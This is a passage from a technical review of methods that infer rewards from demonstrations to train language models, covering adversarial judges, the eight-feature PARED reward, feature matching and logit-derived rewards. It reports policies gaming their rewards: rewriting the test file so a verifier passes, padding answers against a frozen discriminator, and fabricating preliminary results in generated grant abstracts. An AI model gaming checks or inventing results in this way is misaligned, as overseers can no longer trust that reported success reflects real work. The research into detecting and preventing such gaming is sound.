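One likely reason is that RAL's judge has to check a product in a single token, with no working, which is close to the task that SFT failed. The policy can use up to 2,048 tokens to work the product out. Extra parameters may make up for the judge's missing steps. RARO's critic was only as large as its policy, but it could reason, and it stopped working when Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning. A small judge that reasons would be a good test of this explanation, but RAL's experiments don't include one.

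The learned reward could also be simple in the sense that a short rule, such as "closer to the right number is better", describes most of it. Some evidence supports this rule. Judges gave lower scores to answers with larger numerical errors, and the correlation was stronger for larger judges. The same held for molecules, with error measured as the number of atoms by which a formula was wrong. In Countdown-Code, RAL also reduced the average numerical error more steadily than the verifier did, which fits a reward that gives partial credit.

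The negative correlations do not by themselves show that the judge tracks an answer's distance from the correct one. Correct answers have zero error, so a judge that only separated right from wrong would also produce a negative correlation. Showing that it tracks distance would require measuring the correlation among wrong answers alone.

A perfect judge would give no partial credit here, since the references never contain a near miss. Any credit for being close therefore comes from the judge's limits, such as checking a product's rough size more reliably than its middle digits. This credit is still useful to a policy that rarely succeeds, but it comes from how the network generalises, not from the references. Bou and colleagues did not try the multiplication judge on longer numbers or train a small model to imitate it. Either experiment would help show whether the judge had learned a short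 rule.

Larger judges don't always help. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that outsiders can only query for text. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. With a larger student, going from 7 to 14 billion lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. They attribute these drops to a loss of balance between student and discriminator. RAL's update gate may prevent that imbalance, but the tasks also differ, and a larger judge has more to gain when checking a product than when comparing chat styles.

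### Why the judge has to keep training

Bou and colleagues tested a fixed judge on a task with no verifier. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a plausible research abstract without giving it a topic. The references were 5,000 medical and biomedical abstracts. With a 14-billion-parameter judge trained alongside the policy, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then recovered to about its original level.

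For comparison, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge and left it unchanged throughout. Unlike the RAL judge's prompt, Haiku's named the biomedical domain and included a real abstract beside each generated one. The policy earned a reward whenever Haiku mistook its abstract for the real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. In a separate test, Haiku classified few of these abstracts as biomedical.

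A judge that keeps training would penalise such repetition. If one real abstract in a thousand is about oysters, compared with 98% of the generated ones, the best judge gives an oyster abstract a score of about 0.001, because almost all the oyster abstracts it sees are generated. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the two judges also differed in model and in the form of the reward.

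Ye and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between a frozen discriminator and an updated one of the same kind. Their student began to exploit the frozen one after about 300 steps by writing overlong answers, while training with the updated one stayed stable for thousands of steps. The gains over SFT were modest. GPT-4o scored the models' answers against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 with the discriminator, compared with 50.6 for SFT and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. On Dolly, a set of instructions from outside the training data, the student scored 50.4 with the discriminator and 48.2 with SFT, which was lower than its score before training (49.1). Human judges also preferred the discriminator-trained models in most comparisons.

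A reward that keeps changing also has a drawback. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best discriminator's score for an answer is log(ρ/π) plus a constant for each prompt, so the reward depends on the current policy, π, as well as on the distribution of demonstrations, ρ. Suppose GPT-5-Chat answers in style A 80% of the time and style B 20% of the time, while the student currently does the reverse. The reward for A is then log 16, or 2.77, higher than the reward for B. Once the student matches GPT-5-Chat, the difference is zero.

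Replaying old answers makes the reward steadier. If the student used each style half the time in earlier rounds, and half the discriminator's examples come from those rounds, the difference shrinks to 2.01. Ma and colleagues reran Ye and colleagues' method with two students and three judge models. The original method beat SFT by 0.1 to 2.4 points on average, and replay added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

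The formula also means that these methods infer a simple reward only in a limited sense. When a question has one correct answer, log(ρ/π) only separates right answers from wrong ones. For open-ended writing, it reflects every difference between the policy's text and the references, including many that any short description of good writing would leave out.

### Grant abstracts

In the most ambitious test, the policy received the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and had to write the abstract. The references were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 financial year. Evaluators saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. In the table, 50% means the evaluators did no better than guessing.

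| Writer | Human experts fooled | Language-model judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| SFT | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human experts all had or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field. The untrained model already fooled them almost half the time. Their result for RAL has a margin of error of 9 points, so the 11-point gain from training is uncertain. The gain is much clearer against the five language-model judges, none of which was used in training.

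SFT's 4% is surprisingly low for a method that trains directly on real abstracts. Bou and colleagues sampled from the SFT model at temperature 1, and a lower temperature might have helped, as it did in the comparisons with text GANs. The SFT model also wrote its abstracts without planning first.

The test measures resemblance to real abstracts, and a better abstract could easily do worse. Experts spotted abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 more often than those by the untrained Qwen3, a far weaker model. Rewarding resemblance can also encourage fabrication. Real proposals describe preliminary findings, so the trained policy learned to include some, although it was given only a title. One of its abstracts, about kidney injury, reports that a new nanomedicine outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. That abstract fooled all five language-model judges and most of the human experts.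 Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

### Multiplying the judge by a verifier

When a verifier exists but misses something, a judge can supplement it. *Right in the Right Way* introduces VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), in which the reward is the verifier's score of 0 or 1 multiplied by the discriminator's probability D. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however human it looks. The average reward is the pass rate times the average D among passing answers.

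The clearest experiment used a version of Countdown-Code in which the policy could cheat by rewriting the test. The policy returned both its solution and the test file, and the verifier ran that file. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on demonstrations, 10% of which cheated this way. With the verifier alone, more than 96% of the policy's outputs cheated, even when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, 1% cheated, and the share of puzzles the policy actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a verifier that couldn't be cheated.

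Cheating appeared under VARL around step 30, then died out. The formula for the best discriminator suggests why. If 96% of the policy's passing answers cheat and 10% of the demonstrations do, a cheating answer gets D = 0.09 and an honest one gets 0.96. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them did much worse on this task, because a cheating answer still received the full point from the verifier.

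By the same formula, the best discriminator rewards cheating more than honesty whenever the policy cheats less often than the demonstrations, which cheat 10% of the time. So matching the demonstrations doesn't explain the policy's 1% cheating rate. Perhaps the policy had stopped exploring cheating and so no longer received the higher reward for it.

VARL's other experiments used the discriminator to preserve style. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as a human programmer's. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy but rewrote whole programs. In story writing, a language model's preferences replaced the verifier, and VARL raised the share of stories preferred to a human's from 2% to 22%. Training on the preferences alone did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with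 10% of human stories.

Without the verifier, VARL's discriminator barely improved accuracy on Countdown-Code, whereas RAL's judge succeeded on a similar version of the task. Judge size is only part of the difference, since RAL reached 71.8% even with a judge no larger than the policy. VARL made one pass through 15,000 examples, or about 117 updates, while RAL ran for thousands of updates. RAL's policy also came from a newer family of models already trained to reason, its judge had the puzzle's rules in its prompt, and none of its references contained cheating.

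## A reward built from eight readable features

The largest judges in the RAL experiments had many times more parameters than the policies they trained, so nobody could inspect them and see what they rewarded. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead uses PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), a method that infers a reward with 44 weights and a bias. PARED is the most direct test so far of a deliberately small reward for text. The learned reward improved a fine-tuned model in every setting they tried, but two of its eight features come from a large language model that already judges quality.

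### From an answer to eight numbers

PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness are two scores from 1 to 10, divided by 10. Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, assigns them by following a written rubric.
- Five topic proportions come from latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates each group's share of a text.
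- Length is the number of tokens divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and the 28 products of two different features. It takes a weighted sum of these 44 inputs, adds a bias, and converts the total into a probability D that the answer is a demonstration. The reward for the answer is log D. The products let one feature's effect on the reward depend on another, so extra length can raise the reward more in a harmless answer than in a harmful one.

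Training works as follows:

1. Fit the discriminator to demonstrations and answers from the starting policy.
2. Let the current policy write four answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. Refit the discriminator. Half the weight in the fit goes to the original data, and half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations, with the newest counting most.
4. Score the new answers with log D, update the policy by GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and return to step 2.

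The topic groups stay fixed, and only the 44 weights and the bias change. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every answer exactly when the policy and the demonstrations have the same averages on all 44 quantities. This is the stopping condition of maximum-entropy IRL, with squares and products of the features added. Anything the features don't capture, such as a factual error that Gemma doesn't detect, has no effect on the reward.

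### Results against fine-tuning

The prompts come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which mixes ordinary requests with harmful ones. GPT-5.1 answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child of about 9 to 13, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single policy serves both. The policy's prompt identifies the audience only as "Population: A" or "Population: B", so the policy has to learn from training what the letters mean.

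Every policy started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy with this starting model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the win rates below leave out pairs where its choice changed with the order. The "two scores" rows show results for reinforcement learning on the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness, with no discriminator. In the DPO row, the demonstrations are the preferred answers and the policy's own answers are the rejected ones.

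| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Two scores | 72.4% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then two scores | 73.8% | – |

The margins of error are between 2 and 4 points. With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT beat PARED, and PARED after SFT beat both. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT, and doing SFT first added almost nothing. With an eighth of the data, SFT fell by 21 points and PARED by 7.5, as one would expect if a small reward class needs fewer examples.

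The comparison at 500 demonstrations isn't quite fair to SFT, though. SFT made a single pass through the data in both conditions, while PARED always took 1,250 training steps. Ren and colleagues found that SFT can improve a lot with repeated passes over a small dataset, so a longer SFT run might have closed some of the gap.

Without SFT, PARED had a slightly higher win rate than SFT for adults (75.3% against 71.9%) but a much lower one for children (68.7% against 85.8%). This difference is consistent with the choice of features. GPT-5.1's instructions for children called for simple words, refusals on anything risky and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult. The harmlessness score captures some of that, but no feature measures how simple the words are. When PARED started from the SFT model, which had already learned the style, it raised the win rate to 80.1% for adults and 91.5% for children.

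### What the demonstrations add to two ready-made scores

The plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness uses no demonstrated answers. When training started from the original model, the average did as well as PARED, so inferring 44 weights from 4,000 demonstrations did not improve the result in that case. It also scored higher than PARED with 500 demonstrations, although it trained on more prompts. Most of PARED's success without SFT could therefore come from information about good answers that Gemma already contains.

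The inference mattered more after SFT, where the plain average lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. The scoring rubrics may be one reason. The helpfulness rubric gives a refusal 1 or 2 out of 10 even when the request is dangerous, and it doesn't penalise fulfilling a harmful request. A refusal might score 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, while full compliance scores 10 and 1. Both average 0.55 after scaling, so the plain average favours neither response. The demonstrations contain many refusals, especially for children, and a discriminator can learn from them how to trade off the two scores.

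This advantage didn't carry over to a second model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters:

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 50.1% |
| PARED | 51.7% |
| Two scores | 68.4% |
| SFT, then PARED | 61.8% |
| SFT, then two scores | 75.9% |

PARED still improved on SFT, mainly for children, but the plain average beat it by 14 points or more from either starting point. SFT on the same demonstrations had gained nothing over the original model, so GPT-5.1's answers apparently had few qualities that the judge rewarded and Gemma lacked. Rewarding resemblance to those answers would then help little, whereas a policy that maximises a quality score can outperform the demonstrator. Similarly, in Ghosh and colleagues' work on describing tables, nearly all the improvement came from using a reward and very little from inferring its weights.

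PARED did better in a third setting, which used Qwen, a different set of prompts (UltraFeedback), and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. SFT reached 56.1%, PARED 71.7%, and PARED after SFT 66.6%. The extra SFT stage may have hurt here, though the margins of error overlap.

### How a frozen reward made answers longer

Because the reward has named features, Wiliński and colleagues could trace one of its failures to particular weights. When they repeated the Qwen run from the SFT model without refitting the discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens over the run, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

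In the adult discriminator, length had a weight of +2.57, squared length +2.75, length times harmlessness +2.68, and length times helpfulness −1.78. If an answer that scores 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens and nothing else changes, these terms add 2.8 to the discriminator's total (ignoring interactions with the topics). That multiplies the odds of "demonstration" by about 16, so padding an answer was an easy way to earn reward.

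By the end, the discriminator usually scored the policy's answers above the real demonstrations. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random policy answer, had fallen to 0.076, compared with 0.5 for chance.

The answers likely grew longer because the discriminator had almost nothing to learn from after SFT. Its AUC at the start of training was only about 0.52, so the weights rested on small and perhaps accidental differences between answers of ordinary length. The policy then moved to lengths where those weights no longer applied. When PARED started from the original model, whose answers were easier to tell from the demonstrations, the frozen reward caused no such growth. The discriminator hadn't simply learned that experts write more, since the demonstrations were no longer than the SFT model's answers on average.

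With refitting, the average answer length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, because once the policy's answers are longer than the demonstrations, the weights on length shift to count against longer answers. The AUC stayed near 0.54. The policy trained with the refitted reward won 85.8% of comparisons with the original model. The policy trained with the frozen reward won 58.1%, far below SFT alone.

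Removing length from the list of features worked about as well:

| Features and starting point | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, from the original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight features, from SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven features (no length), from the original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven features (no length), from SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With the length feature removed, freezing the reward hurt performance very little, and PARED alone beat SFT's 79.0%. The seven-feature results come from a separate round of judging, so comparisons with the eight-feature results are approximate. Still, deleting one feature raised the score by 12 points, which shows how much the results depend on who picks the features. The gain may also partly reflect how the judge treats length, since a policy that needn't match the demonstrations' length can write longer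 answers, which language models often rate higher.

### Better answers, but not closer to the demonstrations

If PARED works by matching features, the policy's features should move towards those of the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues measured the gap with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Each run has its own topic groups, so only the change within a run is meaningful.

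| Run | Gap at the start | Gap at the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, from the original model | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback, from the original model | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF, from the original model | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, from SFT | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback, from SFT | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF, from SFT | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The gap shrank in every run that started from an original model, though only slightly for Gemma. It grew in every run that started from SFT, including the one with the highest win rate, 85.8%. Closer imitation, as these features measure it, therefore can't explain that win rate. Part of the gain may come from the modest increase in length, and part from the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which the policy can raise beyond the demonstrators' level.

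The evaluation is also open to doubt because every win rate comes from one language model, Gemini, and no people rated the answers. Gemma, the model behind the two quality scores, also comes from Google and may share some of Gemini's biases. Language models produced the demonstrations too, despite the paper's title, so the experiments don't test whether eight features could capture what human experts do.

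### A fixed discriminator that never sees a demonstration

PARED hides most of the text from its discriminator, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of merely learning the demonstrator's style, a risk also seen with Fanconi and colleagues' critic. In a separate test, the discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an AUC of about 0.87. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC was 0.68, so much of what the eight features detected was evidently the difference between the two models.

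Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, had dealt with the same problem by not showing the discriminator any demonstrations. They first fine-tuned a model on GPT-4's answers, then trained a discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from its answers before fine-tuning. Both sets come from nearly the same network, so the discriminator can't tell them apart by quirks of GPT-4's style that the model failed to pick up. They trained the discriminator once and used it to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, with no further training.

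The reward is log D − log(1 − D). For the best possible discriminator, this equals log π_SFT − log π_start, the logarithm of the factor by which fine-tuning multiplied the answer's probability. That is the fine-tuned policy's implied reward, so a perfect discriminator would add no information beyond the two models' probabilities. Any advantage has to come from how an imperfect discriminator generalises, as in Swamy and colleagues' account of reward models. Choosing the answer with the highest reward shifts the output further in the direction fine-tuning had already moved the model.

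In the helpfulness test, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred the selected answers to plain SFT answers in 93.2% of cases and preferred the SFT answers in 2.9%. In the harmlessness test, which used the much older GPT-2, the figures were 67.7% and 17.6%. The selected answers did about as well as answers chosen with a reward model trained on human preferences, winning more often on harmlessness (42.2% to 22.7%) and less often on helpfulness (31.8% to 38.3%).

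Separate reward models also scored the harmlessness answers. The demonstrations scored 1.70, SFT 1.79, SPIN at most 1.77, and Sun and van der Schaar's method 2.33 when it chose the best of 50 answers per prompt. SFT and, at its best, SPIN also scored slightly above the demonstrations, although Sun and van der Schaar conclude that their method can surpass the demonstrator and SPIN can't. Their method's lead is much larger, but some of it comes from extra computation at inference, since SFT and SPIN wrote only one answer per prompt.

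PARED's reward helped much less when Wiliński and colleagues used it to choose among 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B. The highest-scoring answer beat a randomly chosen one in 58.2% of decided comparisons. The researchers attribute this partly to how similar the 16 answers were.

### Thousands of features instead of eight

PARED needs a person to choose its features. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take features from a neural network instead. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), runs each text through a frozen copy of the starting model and records the activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The result is a vector φ of several thousand unnamed numbers.

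For each context, the loss is the squared distance between two averages:

loss = ‖ average φ of the policy's continuations − average φ of human continuations ‖²

The data usually contain just one human continuation y per context, but that is enough to estimate the gradient. The policy writes n continuations, and each earns the reward

r = 2 φ(own) · φ(y) − 2 × average of φ(own) · φ(other), over the policy's other continuations

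where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term rewards resemblance to the human text, and the second penalises resemblance to the policy's other attempts.

Suppose the continuation is a single word and φ records which word it is. The policy writes "cat" three times and "dog" once. If the human wrote "cat", each "cat" earns 2 − 4/3 = 0.67 and "dog" earns 0. If the human wrote "dog", each "cat" earns −1.33 and "dog" earns 2. If people use the two words equally often, "cat" averages −0.33 and "dog" averages 1, so the policy learns to write "dog" more. A reward for resemblance alone would give both words the same average, so it would not correct the imbalance.

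EBFT is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL. Jelassi and colleagues analyse a version with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, though they don't use the penalty in their experiments. In that version, the best policy has the usual exponential form, with a weighted sum of the continuation's features as the reward. Ziebart and colleagues' model and PARED apply the same few weights everywhere, whereas EBFT has a separate set of several thousand for each context and never computes them. EBFT therefore does not restrict the reward to a simple one. It also produces no reward that could score an answer to a new prompt, since the formula needs the human continuation.

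The coding experiments used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the translation experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The policy wrote only 8 tokens at a time for code and 4 for translation, starting from many points in each human text. The verifier column shows results from reinforcement learning on unit tests for code and on BLEU for translation. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out human text.

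| Task and measure | SFT | EBFT | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions, most probable answer correct | 48.3% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Coding questions, at least one of 16 answers correct | 72.8% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Coding questions, validation loss (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |
| Raw code, most probable answer correct | 50.4% | 54.8% | – |
| Translation, COMET quality score | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |
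| Translation, validation loss (lower is better) | 1.782 | 1.670 | 2.454 |

EBFT beat SFT in every row of the table and roughly matched the verifier on code without running any tests. It also transferred better to programming languages absent from the training data, raising accuracy from 50.6% to 52.4%, while SFT lowered it to 46.5%. The table gives each method's best results over the settings tried, which favours EBFT a little because it had nine settings per task and SFT had four.

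EBFT's lower validation loss is odd, because SFT directly minimises that loss on the training data. Jelassi and colleagues point out that EBFT approximates the same objective when the features are rescaled by a step called whitening and the policy is already close to the data. That explains why EBFT lowers the loss, but not why it lowers it more than SFT does. SFT may have begun to overfit, or training on the policy's own text may act as a regulariser.

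The gains also don't depend much on what the frozen network has learned. Giving it random weights hurt only modestly, and replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. Removing the whitening hurt more. With four samples and thousands of features, whitening makes any two different continuations count as completely dissimilar, so the penalty for resemblance only counts exact duplicates. Much of EBFT's benefit may therefore come from simpler ingredients: short practice runs, a comparison with the human text, and a penalty for repetition.

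All this sampling is slow. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours with EBFT and half an hour with SFT, though Jelassi and colleagues describe the EBFT implementation as under-optimised.

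## Reading a reward out of an existing language model

PARED and the adversarial methods infer a reward from demonstrations and use it to train a model. Other researchers start from a trained model and compute a reward from its outputs or internal scores. Developers could use such a reward in place of reward models trained on human preferences, and auditors could use it to learn what a model's training rewarded. Both uses depend on how fully the model's behaviour determines the reward.

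### Treating logits as values

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, compute a reward for every token from the logits of an ordinary language model, with no further training. Like Wulfmeier and colleagues, they treat the logits as the Q function of a soft-optimal policy, then work backwards to the reward. With an entropy weight of 1, the calculation for a given answer goes like this:

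1. Run the model over the prompt and the answer, and record the logits at every position.
2. Take the logit of each token in the answer. This is Q(s, a).
3. Take the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at the next position. This is V(s′), which is zero after the last token.
4. Subtract to get the reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

The last step is to solve the soft Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), for r. Suppose a token has a logit of 6.0, and V is 7.0 at its own position and 7.5 at the next. The token's probability is exp(6.0 − 7.0) ≈ 0.37, and its reward is 6.0 − 7.5 = −1.5.

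The idea has precursors. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) derived step-by-step rewards from likelihood-trained models and used those rewards to train on inputs without reference outputs. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the logits of a model trained with DPO also act as a Q function for some token-level reward, although DPO compares only whole answers.

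### What the equivalence proves

Li and colleagues prove that the logits of a language model trained by maximum likelihood solve an offline IRL problem, which needs only demonstrations. The problem is to find the Q that maximises the average of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrated tokens. That difference is log π(a | s), so the proof restates the equivalence between next-token prediction and maximum-entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward.

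The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the result: the demonstrations are near-optimal, and each token changes the text in a predictable way. The algebra doesn't need the first assumption, since it works equally well for a model trained on shuffled words. The quality of the demonstrations matters only if we want to interpret the reward as a measure of quality.

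The solution isn't unique either, because likelihood training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit at one position raises the reward of the token chosen there by 5 and lowers the reward of the token before it by 5. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the result, argues that the two problems have the same set of solutions. It concludes that the logits are the soft Q function and that pretraining builds a reward reflecting the "logical consistency of the data". Neither conclusion follows, because the shared set contains a different solution for every choice of logit level at every position, and the reward favours whatever was frequent in the data, whether or not it was logical.

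### Behaviour fixes the total but not its division

A two-token example shows which parts of a reward can be recovered. Suppose a model starts with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it writes x or y with equal probability. After B, it writes x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1. The probabilities of the four possible texts are then 0.30 for Ax, 0.30 for Ay, 0.36 for Bx and 0.04 for By.

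If the model is soft-optimal with an entropy weight of 1, each text's log-probability is its total reward minus log Z, which is the same for all four. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between the totals. Bx's total must be 0.18 higher than Ax's and 2.20 higher than By's. Adding the same number to all four totals leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they determine each text's total reward only up to a constant for each prompt. They can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

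They also leave open how the total divides between the tokens. Here are three divisions that produce exactly this model, with the first token's reward before the second's:

| Text | Log-probabilities | All on the last token | A third division | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | −0.5, −0.7 | 0, −1.2 | −2.5, 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Ay | −0.5, −0.7 | 0, −1.2 | −2.5, 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Bx | −0.9, −0.1 | 0, −1.0 | 0.1, −1.1 | −1.0 |
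| By | −0.9, −2.3 | 0, −3.2 | 0.1, −3.3 | −3.2 |

The log-probabilities come from setting V to zero everywhere, and the third division comes from setting V to 2 after A and −1 after B. If we took the token rewards literally, A would be the better opening under the log-probabilities but much worse than B under the third division.

Moving reward between steps in this way is called reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the added reward is the difference between some function of the new state and the same function of the old one. Designers use shaping because a policy learns faster from frequent rewards than from a single reward at the end. In text, every prefix is a separate state, so the function can take any value at each prefix. Li and colleagues recognise that their reward is a shaped version of the log-probability, so they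 make no claim about how close it is to a token's true reward and analyse only comparisons between whole answers.

Observing more of the model's text doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that the reward of an entropy-seeking agent can be recovered up to a constant by observing the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. This is little help with text, because appending a token always has the same effect. The scale of the reward must also be assumed, because the entropy weight is unknown and doubling both the weight and the reward doesn't change the probability of any text.

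### Ranking answers by their probability

The reward from the logits, summed over an answer, is log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt). V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so this total ranks answers by probability. That tends to favour short answers, because each further token can only lower the probability.

Li and colleagues tested a different score, which gives the first token's reward a weight of 1 and reduces the weight with each further token, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence later ones. On their main benchmark, the weight falls by 7% per token and levels off at 0.03 after about 50 tokens. In two other experiments, it falls by 5% per token and never levels off.

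When tokens have unequal weights, the ranking depends on how the reward is divided between them. Suppose the second token in the two-token example counts half. If each token's reward is its log-probability, Ax scores −0.86 and Bx −0.97, so Ax ranks higher. If the same total reward is all on the last token, Ax scores −0.60 and Bx −0.51, so Bx ranks higher. The tested score therefore depends on the level of the logits, which likelihood training doesn't determine, and the theorems about total reward don't cover it. The paper gives no results for the unweighted total, so it isn't clear what the weights contributed.

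The main benchmark, RM-Bench, consists of pairs of answers, one better than the other. Li and colleagues scored the answers with a reward computed from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared this method with asking the same model for a verdict and with using reward models trained on preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

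| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Same model, asked if an answer is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Same model, asked to compare two answers | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork, trained reward model (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
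| Nemotron, trained reward model (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

Matching trained reward models without any training is impressive, but the lead of 0.1 points over Skywork means little. The trained models' scores on the four subjects average to their overall figures. For the reward from logits, the four scores average 71.5 but the overall figure is 70.2, so the pairs were probably weighted differently for the two kinds of reward. The method is strongest on chat but close to guessing on mathematics, code and hard pairs, and simply asking the model did better on mathematics and hard pairs.

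The benchmark also doesn't test the paper's central claim, that next-token prediction alone produces a good reward model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had gone through preference training and reinforcement learning after its training on next-token prediction, so its probabilities already reflected judgements about which answers are better. Running the same test on the base model would have separated the effect of next-token prediction from that of the later training.

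These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found for likelihood training, because those correlations were computed across answers to different prompts, where V(prompt) doesn't cancel.

The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. In another test, Li and colleagues used questions with answers suited to four fields and instructed the model to favour one field. On the academic test set, the preferred answer received the highest reward 76.9% of the time under the academic instruction and 30.4% under the entertainment one. This flexibility helps developers who want a reward model that follows instructions, but it makes the model's own goals harder to identify, because each prompt produces a different reward.

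### Training a model on its own reward

Any model is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, so reinforcement learning on this reward with the matching entropy bonus would leave the model unchanged. Li and colleagues drop the entropy bonus, so the best policy always writes the most probable complete answer. In the two-token example, that answer is Bx, even though A is the more likely first token.

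Their experiment kept a small penalty, with weight 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. For the unweighted reward, the best policy raises each answer's probability to the power 101 and rescales. Bx, originally 1.2 times as probable as Ax, becomes about 100 million times as probable. Training on the reward thus works like sampling at a very low temperature, with the temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

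Li and colleagues also prove that this can bring a model closer to the expert. They assume that the expert is soft-optimal for a true reward between 0 and 1 per token, and that the reinforcement learning is exact. For answers of T tokens and an entropy weight λ, they derive two bounds on how much reward each model loses relative to the expert:

- likelihood-trained model: on the order of T²ε
- the same model after reinforcement learning on its own reward: at most 2λTε

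Here ε is the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any context, including contexts that never occur in the data. This is a very demanding measure. If people make some typing error once in a million times and the model makes it once in a billion, ε is already at least 6.9. No policy can lose more than T in total, so with λ = 1 the second bound is uninformative as soon as ε exceeds 0.5. (The proof of the first bound drops a square root from a standard inequality, but the bound follows directly from the definition of ε.)

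A third bound covers comparisons between answers. The probability that one answer is preferable to another, computed from the inferred reward, is within λTε/2 of its value under the true reward. For 1,000 tokens and λ = 1, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002.

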